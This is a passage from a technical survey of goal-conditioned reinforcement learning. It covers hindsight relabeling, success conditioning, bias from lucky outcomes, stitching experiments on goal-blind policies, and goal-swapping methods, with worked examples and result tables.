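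Averaging does harm when tasks pass through the same states but need different actions there. If their trajectories don't overlap, there is nothing to average, and if the tasks need similar actions, pooling gives a less noisy estimate of the right one. When tasks do conflict, the harm depends on how well reweighting can correct for it. At the fork, reweighting removes the harm completely, because a right turn never leads to the left end and so gets zero weight. It works less well for actions that reach the goal only sometimes or slowly.

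Another of their examples shows how repeating relabeled imitation can affect a policy. Only action 1 achieves one task, while another task follows from action 1 with probability 0.3 and from action 3 with probability 0.4. The calculation in the table below keeps only these two tasks, commands each half the time, and starts from a policy that already takes the best action for each. Every round trains an exact imitator on new data from the previous round's policy.

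| Round | Chance of taking action 1 on the second task | Success on the second task | Goal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Limit | 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

After one round, the policy's behaviour still changes considerably with the goal. It fails because action 1 is too common in the pool it starts from. This differs from the fault at the fork, where a network might never learn to use the goal, although an exact fit would require it to. A better fit would fix that network but not the averaging. In this example, though, repeated averaging eventually produces a policy that ignores the goal, even with no fitting error in any round.

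Eysenbach and colleagues' remedy is to start the reweighting from the policy for the right goal. They train a second, goal-blind imitator π_N(a | s) and set the new policy proportional to

b(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

With exact fits, the ratio is proportional to the Q-value, so the averaging drops out. In the table's example, the policy would keep taking action 3 on the second task and stay at 0.40.

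The correction requires knowing how the collecting policy acts under each command, which can't be learned from recordings without commanded goals. It also doesn't fix goal-blindness, because if π has learned to ignore the goal, it matches π_N, the ratio is 1, and the new policy is the same as the collecting policy.

The proof that this method converges assumes finitely many states, actions and tasks, and an exact fit in every round. It also requires a filter on the relabeled data. A trajectory collected under one command can be relabeled with another goal only if the policy would have produced it with nearly the same probability under that goal, within a factor of 1 ± ε. The final policy's return is then within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best return. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this is 198, more than the largest return possible. A much smaller ε would give a meaningful bound but discard most of the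 relabeled data. At the fork, if the agent obeys 95 percent of commands, a right turn made under "left end" is 19 times as likely under "right end", so the filter would discard it. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested there.

That version still behaved as the analysis predicts. In a small navigation task where one goal was commanded nine times as often as the other, ordinary relabeled imitation learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal, while the corrected method learned near-optimal routes to both. On GCSL's own benchmark tasks, the correction produced a median gain of only 3 percent. The median gain rose to 149 percent when the researchers skewed the actions in those tasks, and to 62 percent when they skewed the goals. They suggest that existing benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their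 data are close to uniform.

Plain imitation has a guarantee if every round uses the same commanded goal, because then there is nothing to average. But an agent with only one goal doesn't need a goal input.

### Success conditioning

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) examines this single-goal case. Success conditioning means collecting trajectories, keeping the ones that succeeded, and imitating their actions. Fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers is an example. The new probability of action a in state s is b(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s), where b(a | s) is the action's original probability, Q(s, a) is the chance of success after that action, and V(s) is the average chance of success from that state.

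Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution to a constrained optimization problem. It maximizes a first-order estimate of the gain in success, subject to a limit on how far the policy moves. The distance is the χ² divergence, which averages (new probability / old probability − 1)² over the old policy's actions. The user doesn't choose the limit. It comes from the data, through a quantity Russo calls action-influence:

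action-influence = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s))²

The standard deviation is taken over the actions the old policy might choose. In every state, the action-influence equals both the χ² divergence and the relative gain in success from choosing the next action with the new policy. If the old policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, the action-influence is 0.0001. One round of success conditioning then raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 percent of the possible improvement.

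Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. This is consistent with the 13 percent loss, because Russo compares the new policy with the one that produced the pooled data, while Eysenbach and colleagues compare it with the better policy the agent had for each separate goal.

The result applies to the fork if we treat each goal in turn as "success". With the door on the right and e = 0.05, the action-influence for "left end" is 19, because conditioning on that goal raises the chance of reaching it from 5 to 100 percent. For "right end" it is about 0.05. Their average, weighted by how often each label occurs, is exactly 1 for any e above zero, whereas I(A; G | S) shrinks steadily as exceptions become rarer.

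If the collecting policy never varies its action, its action-influence is zero. At e = 0, conditioning on "right end" returns the collecting policy unchanged, and conditioning on "left end" is undefined because no trajectory got there. Russo's results assume that success is possible from every state, so they don't cover the "left end" case. The relevant variation is in the data pooled across commands. An obedient collecting policy may always do the same thing for a given command, but different commands still produce different turns.

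Russo points out that the χ² divergence could serve as a diagnostic, since computing it requires only the two policies and no new trials. It would clearly show the problem at the fork, where an exact policy for "left end" with the door on the right should have a divergence of 19 from the pooled behaviour, and a goal-blind network would have a divergence of 0. A small value is harder to interpret in a task where nobody knows the right answer in advance, because it could mean either that the actions had little influence or that the network didn't learn what influence they had. Russo leaves open whether the diagnostic is useful in realistic training.

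Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. Each round multiplies an action's probability by Q/V, so an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Their analysis covers finite problems with exactly known values, and they credit Štrupl and colleagues with an earlier convergence proof for an equivalent method.

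Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by only about 1.02, so the agent would need 230 rounds to choose it 99 percent of the time. For problems with many steps and discounted rewards, Brun and Sun's upper bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining gap to the best value, and that power can be arbitrarily large. They present these as worst-case bounds, and typical problems may need fewer rounds.

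None of this shows that GCSL's loop converges to an obedient policy. The theorem would apply if each goal had its own policy and data, but GCSL pools the data from all goals in every round. As the table above shows, pooling can move a policy away from the right answer.

### Goals reached by luck

An exact imitator follows its goal at the fork because only a left turn leads to the left end. Suppose the fork also has a chute that drops the agent at either end with equal probability. The collecting policy takes the chute 90 percent of the time and walks down each arm 5 percent of the time. Of every 100 episodes, 50 end on the left, 45 through the chute and 5 through a left turn. Relabeling marks all 50 as successful examples of reaching the left end.

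An exact imitator given the goal "left end" therefore takes the chute 90 percent of the time and turns left 10 percent of the time. It reaches the left end in 55 percent of episodes, although it could reach it in all of them. Given "right end", it also takes the chute 90 percent of the time, so its goal dependence is only 0.1. The policy nearly ignores its goal, even though the training was perfect and the scene gave no hint of the goal.

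Repeating the process with equal numbers of left and right commands doesn't help. On average, the two policies take the chute 90 percent of the time and each arm 5 percent, the same mix the first round started with, so every later round gives the same result. If each goal had its own data, the odds of turning left rather than taking the chute would double every round, and the agent would turn left 99 percent of the time after 11 rounds.

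Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe the same problem for policies that receive a target reward instead of a place to reach. Their example is a choice between three actions, each of which the collecting policy takes a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but −2.5 on average, and the remaining action never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the gamble, so an imitator that is asked for a reward of 1 earns

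−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

on average, however much data it has. This fits with Russo's guarantee, because the chance of getting exactly 1 does go up, from 50 to 83 percent. The average reward suffers because "exactly 1" is the wrong definition of success. Russo makes a similar point about keeping only trajectories whose total reward exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold helps at first, but a very high one favours actions with erratic results over reliably good ones.

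Paster and colleagues prove that an imitator can reach a target every time if and only if selecting the trajectories that reached the target leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. The chute fails this condition because it leads left half the time overall but every time in the episodes labeled "left end". An imitator can copy the actions in those episodes but not the luck, a point Russo makes in another context.

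Their correction, ESPER, changes the labels. One network sorts trajectories into groups, and another is trained to predict what the environment will do next. The training penalizes groupings that help with this prediction and favors groupings that help predict the agent's actions. The groups therefore reflect what the agent did rather than chance. Each trajectory gets the average reward of its group as its label. In the gambling example, the groups could correspond to the three actions, and requesting a reward of 1 would lead to the safe action.

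Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a policy conditioned on raw rewards, on a scale where 1 is the best possible average. On the gamble, ESPER scored 1.0 and the other policy scored −0.02. Their scores were 0.99 and 0.80 on Connect Four with a partly random opponent, and 0.81 and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. These experiments tested only requests for rewards. Applying the method to places would need a further step, such as labeling each group with its chance of reaching each place.

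Learning values from relabeled data doesn't solve the problem. HER's "future" rule chooses a goal only after seeing where the agent ended up, so a risky move appears under a new goal only when it reached that goal. In the chute example, with random commands and four relabeled copies of each move, 90 percent of the stored chute moves with "left end" as their goal arrived there, although the true chance is 50 percent. If reaching the goal is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay, and both arms are two steps longer than the chute, then walking is worth 0.81. HER would value the chute at 0.9 instead of its true value of 0.5 and choose it under either command, so the agent would be completely goal-blind.

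Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that hindsight experience replay (HER) can be made biased in any finite environment by adding one action, which sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment it learned to take the action every time. They also prove that HER has no such bias in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable from every starting point, which helps to explain why it works well in many simulated robot tasks.

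The bias disappears if the choice of training goal doesn't depend on the outcome. Kaelbling's all-goals updating meets this condition because it also updates the goals the agent missed. Blier and Ollivier's method also draws goals independently, and it directly calculates the effect of reaching a goal, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare success. However, its estimates are noisier than HER's, and it learns less efficiently in deterministic environments. *USHER* (2022) keeps HER's relabeling but adds importance sampling, which weights each example to cancel the bias in how it was selected. *USHER* reports higher success rates than HER in a range of environments with random outcomes.

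Many experiments on relabeling use deterministic environments, where the issue does not arise. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) does so deliberately, to isolate a different error that arises when value updates span several steps of an older policy's behaviour. Paster and colleagues observe that most of the standard offline benchmarks are also deterministic or nearly so. A method that fails to distinguish luck from skill can therefore do well on them.

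## Small experiments that check whether the goal is ignored

An agent that exactly imitates relabeled data has to use its goal wherever two recorded goals require different actions. A trained network may fit the same data differently, and changing the goal while keeping the state fixed can show whether its action depends on the goal. Ghugare and colleagues ran this check on networks trained in worlds of five and seven states. Some of their agents reached the goal only because they ignored it when choosing their first move.

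The experiments were designed mainly to study stitching, which means reaching a goal from a state when no single recording contains both. They therefore pair states with goals that never occur together in the data, which affects what we can conclude about goal use from a success or a failure.

### A goal that no recording reaches

The argument starts from a world with five states and two actions, up and right. One collecting policy starts in state 2 and moves up through state 3 to state 5. Another starts in state 1 and moves right through state 3 to state 4. Each policy produces half of the recordings. An agent that enters state 4 or 5 stays there. The routes cross at state 3, so an agent in state 2 could reach state 4 by moving up and then right, but neither collecting policy does this.

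Relabeling takes its goals from the rest of the same recording, so the data never pair state 2 with goal 4, however many episodes there are. A policy that copies the pooled recordings without a goal input moves up from state 2, then moves up or right with equal probability at state 3. Half of its runs from state 2 therefore end in state 4, which neither collector ever reaches from state 2.

To prove this, Ghugare and colleagues calculate how much weight each distribution gives to the pair, with later arrivals counting for less by the discount factor γ. For the two collectors the answer is 0. For the pooled policy it is the weight on state 2 multiplied by the weight on state 4 in the future of state 2:

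weight on state 2 = (1 − γ) / 2

weight on state 4 after state 2 = (1 − γ)(γ²/2 + γ³/2 + …) = γ²/2

product = γ²(1 − γ) / 4

The weight on state 2 is (1 − γ)/2 because half of the runs start there and leave after one move. The printed proof ends with (1 − γ)²/4, which doesn't follow from the line before it. The series in that line sums to γ²/(2(1 − γ)), which cancels one factor of 1 − γ and leaves a factor of γ². At γ = 0.9, the correct value is about 0.020 and the printed one is 0.0025. The error doesn't affect the lemma, which requires only a positive value.

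An exact imitator's policy is undefined for this pair, because the Bayes' rule formula divides by f(g | s), the share of labels in the state that name the goal, which is zero here. Ghugare and colleagues point out that value learning can still find an action, because moving right from state 3 earns the reward for goal 4 and an update can carry that value back to state 2. But with a simple table of values, this works only if the learner also updates the move from state 2 to state 3 with state 4 as the goal. HER's "future" rule would never choose that goal for that move, whereas Kaelbling's all-goals updating would.

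The need to use the goal also varies across the five states. In state 2 the recorded action is always up, so the goal label adds no information about it. In state 3 the action is up for goal 5 and right for goal 4, and the label adds one bit. A policy can fit these recordings perfectly by using the goal in state 3 and ignoring it in states 1 and 2.

### Forty training runs

Ghugare and colleagues then tested how real networks handle such gaps. They used the Decision Transformer, a network that chooses an action from the recent history of states, actions and targets, and gave it a goal in place of the original version's target reward. They trained it by imitation on relabeled recordings from four small datasets, with ten random seeds for each.

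In the dataset called v1, an episode lasts two actions, and the test is to get from state 1 to state 4 (the numbering differs from that of the lemma). Every recording that leaves state 1 goes up, and every recording with goal 4 goes right. Two simple rules therefore fit the data: going up in state 1 whatever the goal, and going right for goal 4 whatever the state. These rules never conflict in the recordings, but they do in the test, where going up is correct. Three networks went up and reached state 4, while seven went right and failed.

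The v1-stochastic dataset removes the state-based rule. The collecting policies now vary their actions in the starting states, so the correct action in state 1 depends on the goal. For goal 3, the correct action is up. For goal 1, the agent is already in the goal state and the correct action is right, evidently because moving right leaves it in place. All ten networks failed the test.

In v2, which has seven states and episodes of three actions, the test is to get from state 0 to state 4. The only shortcut in these data is to ignore the goal in state 0, and all ten networks did so and succeeded. The v2-stochastic dataset removes this shortcut because the correct action in state 0 is now up for goal 0 and right for goal 6, and none of the ten networks succeeded.

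| Dataset | Test | Does the recorded first move depend on the goal? | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | State 1 to state 4 | No | 3 of 10 |
| v1-stochastic | State 1 to state 4 | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| v2 | State 0 to state 4 | No | 10 of 10 |
| v2-stochastic | State 0 to state 4 | Yes | 0 of 10 |

The contrast between the two versions of v2 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the dataset made no difference, all ten successes would fall in v2 about once in 185,000 tries. For v1, the same calculation gives about one in ten, so the drop from three successes to none is weak evidence by itself.

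Ghugare and colleagues identified the rules by changing the inputs rather than relying on success rates. When a network seemed to ignore its goal, they changed the goal and checked that the outputs stayed the same. They did the same with the state for networks that seemed to ignore it. In v2 they swapped goals at state 0, where the test begins, which is a good place for the check because the transformer has no earlier moves in its history that could affect its choice. They report that the outputs didn't change but give no figure for goal dependence, so it is unclear how close the action probabilities were.

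"Ignoring the goal" describes a single move here. A successful network in v1 still had to go right at the crossing to reach state 4, although the recordings that came from state 1 never went there. Only the goal input could have made it go right. So the network ignored its goal at state 1 and used it one move later, and an average over the whole route would have hidden that difference.

### Why success can mislead

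Every network in v2 succeeded, though all of them ignored the goal at the first move (state 0). In v2-stochastic, the goal helped predict the first move in the training data, and success fell from 100 percent to zero. If the v2-stochastic networks fitted their data, they depended more on the goal at state 0 than the v2 networks did, so ranking the two groups by success would put the networks that ignored the goal first.

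This can happen because the test gives only one command from the starting state, and the usual action in the recordings happens to be correct for that command. A second command from the same state that required the other action would have shown that the agent was just repeating the usual one.

The seven failures in v1 show that reading the goal isn't enough either. Those networks had learned to go right whenever the goal was 4, which was correct in every recording but wrong in state 1. They would pass a goal swap if some other goal made them go up, but they would still be wrong about how to reach state 4. At the fork, "left end" means "turn left" in every layout, so a network that has memorized one action per goal makes the same turn as one that chooses its action from both the goal and its position. On longer routes, the first move toward a goal depends on where the agent is, so the two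 networks can act differently.

The v1 data fit both rules equally well. At state 1, knowing the goal adds no information about the action, and for goal 4, knowing the state adds none. Although the ten networks had the same recordings and architecture, three learned one rule and seven learned the other. A developer could infer very little from a single training run on such data about what the next run would learn.

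### The comparison with waterbirds

Ghugare and colleagues compare stitching with a well-known problem in image classification. The waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and the water birds usually appear against water. A classifier can get most of its training pictures right by using the background. The test uses pictures of water birds on land or land birds on water.

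In both cases, the test combines inputs that rarely or never occur together in training, and a rule that uses only one of those inputs fits the training data well. The fork at e = 0.05 is similar to Waterbirds, where the door corresponds to the background and the goal corresponds to the bird.

The analogy does not extend to the remedy, as Ghugare and colleagues note. A bird classifier should ignore the background, but a policy has to use both the state and the goal. In v1, no input is misleading throughout. The state gives the correct action at state 1, where the habit attached to the goal is wrong, and the goal gives the correct action at the crossing. Training a network to ignore its state everywhere would turn the three successes into failures. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that a blanket penalty on sensitivity to the state helped only slightly in their harder cube tasks.

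The two tasks also differ in what the learner has to know. A picture of a water bird on land contains everything needed to name the bird, but state 1 and goal 4 don't by themselves show that the route begins with a move up. To learn that, a network has to combine a recording that leaves state 1 with a different recording that arrives at state 4.

### Mazes where location gives the direction

The larger experiments use mazes from *D4RL* (2020), a collection of tasks and recordings for offline reinforcement learning. The agent pushes a ball in one family of mazes and controls a four-legged "ant" in the other. The designers meant these mazes to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the state-goal pairs in the tests already occurred together in the recordings.

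They also noticed that the agent's location in the recordings largely predicted its direction. In the top row of the smallest maze, for instance, the agent always moves right, so an imitator can learn to go right there without using the goal. They say the policy that collected the data starts in one region and heads for one of a few goal regions, and that the tests use similar regions.

Ghugare and colleagues illustrate this regularity with an example and a diagram but don't measure it, and its strength probably depends on the dataset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) distinguishes the ant's "play" recordings, which use hand-selected pairs of starts and goals, from its "diverse" recordings, which sample both more broadly. Location should predict direction better in the "play" data. For the ball, *Diffusion Forcing* (2024) describes the recordings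 as random walks that never head for a specific goal, while *JumpStart* describes a controller that follows a planner's route to sampled goals. Either way, the ball should cross many corridors in both directions, which would make its location a poorer guide to its direction.

The way researchers test on these mazes is a separate problem. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a version in which the ant always has the same start and goal. The ball starts in random places, but its goal is also fixed. If the goal never changes, a policy with no goal input could get a perfect score.

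Ghugare and colleagues made new recordings in the same mazes. They gave each collecting policy its own region of the maze, with a small overlap between regions, and chose starts and goals at random within each region. The agent in the top row now goes left in some recordings and right in others. At test time, it has to get from one region to a goal in another. Each task has two to six of these start-goal pairs.

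Where left and right are about equally common, the goal can now add up to one bit of information about the direction, so an imitator can gain much more from reading it. The scene still partly predicts the goal, because an agent outside the overlap always has a goal in its own region. This correlation doesn't determine the direction, so the goal isn't redundant. But because of it, every test gives the network a command it has never received in that place.

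Two imitators, the Decision Transformer and RvS (a plain fully connected network), struggled on these tests. Adding training goals from overlapping trajectories raised the success of both in five of the six mazes. Ghugare and colleagues separated the regions and randomised the directions in the same datasets, so the results don't show how much of the earlier success on *D4RL* came from familiar state-goal pairs and how much from location. They suggest only that the familiar pairs may explain that success.

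The imitators occasionally succeeded. Ghugare and colleagues attribute this to leftover shortcuts like those they found in v1 and v2. But they report the check for ignored inputs only in the toy worlds, so their explanation is an extrapolation for the mazes.

### More data and larger networks

Ghugare and colleagues also trained the Decision Transformer on 10 million recorded steps in the ball mazes, ten times as many as before. Its success on unseen pairs hardly improved. Adding layers to the network made no difference either.

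The result for data follows from the lemma and differs from the result for the fork. If exceptions occur once per thousand episodes on average, going from a thousand episodes to ten thousand cuts the chance of having none from 37 percent to about one in 22,000. More recordings therefore solve the problem of rare exceptions, at least for a learner that uses them. In the divided mazes, a recording that starts in one region and ends deep in another cannot occur, so ten times as many recordings still contain none.

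The result for depth may be less general. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* that larger networks helped considerably in a different setting. Their agents move boxes around a small grid, choose actions from learned values and collect their own data. In one test, agents practise with one of three boxes already in place and then have to move all three. Replacing a value network with two layers of 256 units by one with eight layers of 1,024 units narrowed the gap between practice and test performance. This held even for some Monte Carlo methods, which learn from what followed in the recorded run and don't pass estimates back from one state to another.

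These findings are compatible. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged networks that estimate values, while Ghugare and colleagues deepened one that imitates actions. The relabeled goals also differed. One of the value learners, a deep Q-network, used random states for half of its relabeled goals, so it trained on many state-goal pairs that no single trajectory contains. An imitator that takes its goals from the same trajectory never trains on such pairs, however large its network is.

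Bortkiewicz and colleagues measured only success and didn't swap goals, but their success rates are better evidence of goal use than those on the standard mazes, because the desired arrangement is a separate input and the board doesn't show where the boxes should go. In another of their tests, agents practise moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a six-by-six board and are then tested on moving them to the opposite quarter. Each quarter has nine squares, so an agent that ignored its goal and put one box down somewhere in the correct quarter would be right about one time in nine. The Q-network was nearly perfect with one box, so it must have been using the goal.

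With four boxes, the same Q-network had a success rate of zero, partly because an agent could carry one box ahead to the last quarter while others remained behind, an arrangement that never occurs in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues watched the runs and saw more failures from unfamiliar arrangements as the number of boxes grew. A reader who saw only the success rates could think the agent had stopped following its goal.

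### How far the evidence reaches

Failure on an unseen pair is therefore weak evidence of goal-blindness. The agent may not know the route, may have attached the wrong action to the goal, or may have reached a state it has never seen. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) attributes the lack of stitching in imitators to the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn. It proposes training the network's internal representation of a state to predict later states, which could help an agent that reads its goal but can't connect it to its current position.

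The goal swaps in the toy worlds are more direct, and they show that imitating relabeled data can produce a network that ignores its goal where the goal adds no information. But all forty runs used one architecture in worlds with at most seven states. They also compared only two conditions, one in which the recorded first move never depends on the goal and one in which it does. They didn't test the harder cases in between, where 5 percent or 1 percent of the recordings at the fork break the pattern. A network that fitted those exceptions would use its goal, but these experiments don't establish how many exceptions a network needs to learn to do so.

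Zhou and colleagues come closer to varying how much information the labels contain. When they mixed unrelated states into the training goals, the policies became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, much as they did with distant goals. This experiment is the reverse of the toy comparison, on simulated robot tasks and with several kinds of learner.

However, they measured sensitivity using very small changes to the input, which can miss a policy that uses its goal. Suppose a policy turns left for every goal left of the fork and right for every goal right of it. Moving the goal by a millimetre almost never changes the turn, so the measured sensitivity is close to zero, even though swapping "left end" for "right end" changes the turn every time.

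Small changes are more useful for finding out which part of the scene a policy responds to. Zhou and colleagues measured how sensitive policies were to the state of each object while moving three cubes one after another. An ordinary policy responded to all three cubes at once and failed at the first one. The policy that had learned to copy the responses of a near-goal policy responded mainly to the cube it had to move at each stage, and it completed the task. Because a failing policy soon reaches different situations from a successful one, they repeated the measurement for both along the same scripted route and found the same pattern.

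## Offline benchmarks that vary where training goals come from

Relabeling with goals from the same trajectory leaves out the state-goal pairs on which the networks in the small experiments often failed, so researchers have tried taking training goals from other trajectories or from a generative model. This creates the missing pairs, but relabeled examples are usually trusted because the recorded action did lead to the goal, and with these goals it may not have.

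### False labels and failed attempts

For example, the collecting policy might turn right in 950 of 1,000 relabeled episodes at the fork with the door on the right, and left in the other 50. If the program then adds one copy of every turn and gives each copy one of the two ends at random as its goal, about 500 copies get the goal "left end", and about 475 of those are right turns.

These 475 copies are false labels for an imitator, because imitation treats the recorded action as the correct one for the goal. There are now 550 examples for "left end", and only 75 of them (50 originals and 25 copies) show a left turn. An imitator that matched the data exactly would turn left 14 percent of the time when given "left end", instead of always, and its goal dependence at the fork would fall from 1 to 0.12.

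A value learner can use the same copies because it computes each copy's reward under the new goal. A run that finished on the right gets no reward for "left end", so it counts as a failed attempt. The 475 copies lower the estimated value of turning right under that goal, while the 75 left turns raise the estimated value of turning left.

Marking every recording that misses the new goal as a failure would also be wrong. A recording may stop halfway along a route that another recording completes, and then the agent could have reached the goal by carrying on.

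### Goals from neighbouring trajectories

Ghugare and colleagues keep imitation and choose new goals that the recorded action should still lead to. Before training, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorts all the recorded states into groups of nearby states. Then, for each training example with state s, action a and goal g, the program does the following with probability one half:

1. It finds the group that contains g.
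2. It picks a random state w from that group, often from another trajectory.
3. It replaces g with a random state that came after w in w's own trajectory.

The action led to g, g is close to w, and w led to the new goal, so the action should be a reasonable first move. The argument depends on nearby states being about equally easy to reach. Ghugare and colleagues write this condition as

|p(g | s, a) − p(w | s, a)| ≤ L · ‖g − w‖

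where p is how much a collecting policy visits a state after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, and L is a constant. A thin wall between g and w would break the condition, since the two points would be close in a straight line but far apart on foot.

Under this condition, the new goals approximately match the future states of a policy that switches once from one data-collecting policy to another. The agent may therefore still be unable to follow a route that needs several switches. The proof also assumes that each group contains at most two different states. The maze experiments divided about a million recorded states into 20 to 80 groups, so the average group held at least 12,500.

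The method improved results in most of the mazes. It also improved the fully connected network on all four image-based tasks and the Decision Transformer on three of them, even though a simple numerical distance between images is a crude guide to how far apart two places are. In the mazes, grouping states only by the agent's coordinates improved results further, so the choice of distance matters.

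### Goal swapping

The value-based version of the idea needs no search for nearby trajectories. *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps every recorded move, adds a copy with a goal drawn at random from the dataset, and recomputes the copy's reward. It uses the same 0 and −1 rewards as HER but doesn't discount later ones, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. When several trajectories share a state, repeated updates carry the value of each goal back along all of them.

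Yang and colleagues assume that every goal is reachable from every state in the same environment. They acknowledge that random swapping can still produce state-goal pairs with no connecting route in the dataset, and they leave finding and removing such pairs to future work. They also note that swapping can benefit only methods that pass value estimates from one state to another.

Their own policy training includes an imitation term, which the false labels could damage. They weight that term by the exponential of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do for that goal. A right turn labelled with the goal "left end" has a low advantage, so the policy hardly copies it. Another term favours actions with high learned values, whether or not they appear in the dataset.

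In one demonstration, the recordings followed three fixed paths, each with its own start and goal. In the test, the agent always started from the same place and was given one of the three goals at random. It reached only one of them when trained without goal swapping, but generalized to new combinations of start and goal when trained with it. Because the start stays the same while the goal changes, this comes closer to a goal-swap test than an ordinary benchmark score does. Yang and colleagues present it as an illustration and don't report how often the agent reached each goal.

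They also tested nine simulated tasks, using 500 expert and 2,000 random trajectories for each. On the point maze, swapping raised their method's average total reward from 34.7 to 58.2 and also clearly raised the scores of five established value-based methods. On two tasks in which a robot hand turns a block, their method's average fell from 35.0 to 31.7 and from 16.8 to 11.7. They conclude that swapping does no significant harm. Scores on these two tasks vary widely between episodes, so the falls may be noise, but some harm is also hard to rule out.

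### Actionable Models on real robots

In *Actionable Models* (2021), Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues had already used random goals with recordings from real robots. The agent's view and its goal were both camera images. Seven robot arms had produced the recordings, more than 800,000 episodes, while learning 12 tasks with ordinary rewards. None of the policies that collected the data took a goal as input, so there were no commanded goals to keep.

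Chebotar and colleagues report that Q-learning collapsed when it used only same-trajectory goals. It learned none of their simulated tasks and had a success rate of zero on the real robots. If every stored run ends at its goal with a reward of 1, the training data contain no failures. The printed algorithm has no discounting, so a value function that equals 1 for every state, action and goal fits all of those examples perfectly. Such a function ranks no action above any other, so the resulting policy ignores the goal.

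The next version gave no partial credit, so runs with a random goal earned a reward of 0. In simulation, this version learned only the easiest task, picking up a block and placing it, and did worse on it than imitation. With a large dataset, a random goal often comes from a different scene, so it gives little information about which of two similar movements is better. Agents that collect their own data get more useful failures, because their failed attempts were aimed at the goals they missed.

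The full method treats random goals differently. It cuts a trajectory at a random point and stores the piece twice, once with its last state as the goal and a final reward of 1, and once with a random goal from the whole dataset. For the random goal, the final reward is the learner's current estimate

Q(last state, last action, random goal)

If another recording leads from there to the random goal, training raises that estimate and then the estimates for earlier steps in the first recording. Chebotar and colleagues call this goal chaining.

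The method also penalizes unseen actions. For each stored state and goal, it samples actions with high estimated values that aren't close to the recorded one, and pulls their values toward 0. This assumes that a different action won't lead to the goal unless some recording shows that it does. The assumption is often false, since there may be many ways to pick up a block, but it gives the learner examples of failure that differ only slightly from the successes.

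In 50 trials of each task on the real robots, the resulting policy succeeded 92 percent of the time at grasping the object shown in the goal image, 74 percent at rearranging objects, and 66 percent at placing an object in a container. Without chaining, the success rate for container placing fell to 8 percent. Chebotar and colleagues suggest that such longer tasks are more likely to be spread over several episodes.

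The grasping result is good evidence of goal use. The table held up to eight objects in random positions, and only the goal image showed which one to pick up. An agent that ignored the image would pick the right object about one time in eight with eight objects, and half the time with two. The trials don't show whether the agent would have followed the goal image equally well if its training data had strongly favoured one object in each scene.

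### Weighting the recorded actions

Two methods from 2022 stay closer to imitation and change how much each recorded action counts. *Rethinking Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, by a different group led by R. Yang, introduced Weighted GCSL. This method keeps goals from the same trajectory and multiplies the imitation loss for each action by a weight that depends on the action's estimated advantage and on time. The label is correct because the recorded action led to its goal, but the action may have been a detour. A good advantage estimate gives detours less weight. Weighting can't add state-goal pairs that are missing from the trajectories.

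GoFAR, the method of Ma and colleagues, doesn't relabel at all. It keeps the goals stored with the data and weights each action by a function of

R(s; g) + γ · V(next state; g) − V(s; g)

which is positive when a move turns out better for goal g than the learner expected. This could recover something from the stubborn collecting policy, whose ignored commands teach a plain imitator nothing about the goal. If the weights removed every move that led away from the commanded end, an exact imitator would see only left turns under "left end" and would obey. The goal would matter through the weights, even though it had no effect on the recorded actions. According to Yang and colleagues, GoFAR requires a dataset whose goals cover all the reachable ones.

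Yang and colleagues compared these methods on their own tasks. The scores below are average total rewards, and higher is better.

| Task | GCSL | Weighted GCSL | GoFAR | Actionable Models | Yang and colleagues, with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 9.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 30.4 |
| Slide a puck | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Pick up and place | 7.4 | 6.6 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 33.4 |
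| Reach a point | 36.1 | 37.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Point maze | 26.8 | 29.3 | 28.3 | 0.2 | 58.2 |

Actionable Models did best at sliding and almost completely failed in the maze. Yang and colleagues say that it performs poorly on noisy data, and four fifths of these trajectories were random. The comparison isn't precise enough to separate close scores. The same established method with goal swapping scores 27.4 on the pushing task in one of their tables and 12.0 in another. The methods also differ in much more than their training goals, so we can't tell from the table how much of any gain came from swapping.

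### Generating goals from the pooled collectors

A cleaner test would keep the imitator fixed and change only its training goals. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TD-Aug. The method trains a model to generate states the agent might reach after a recorded action, then gives the imitator some of those states as goals.

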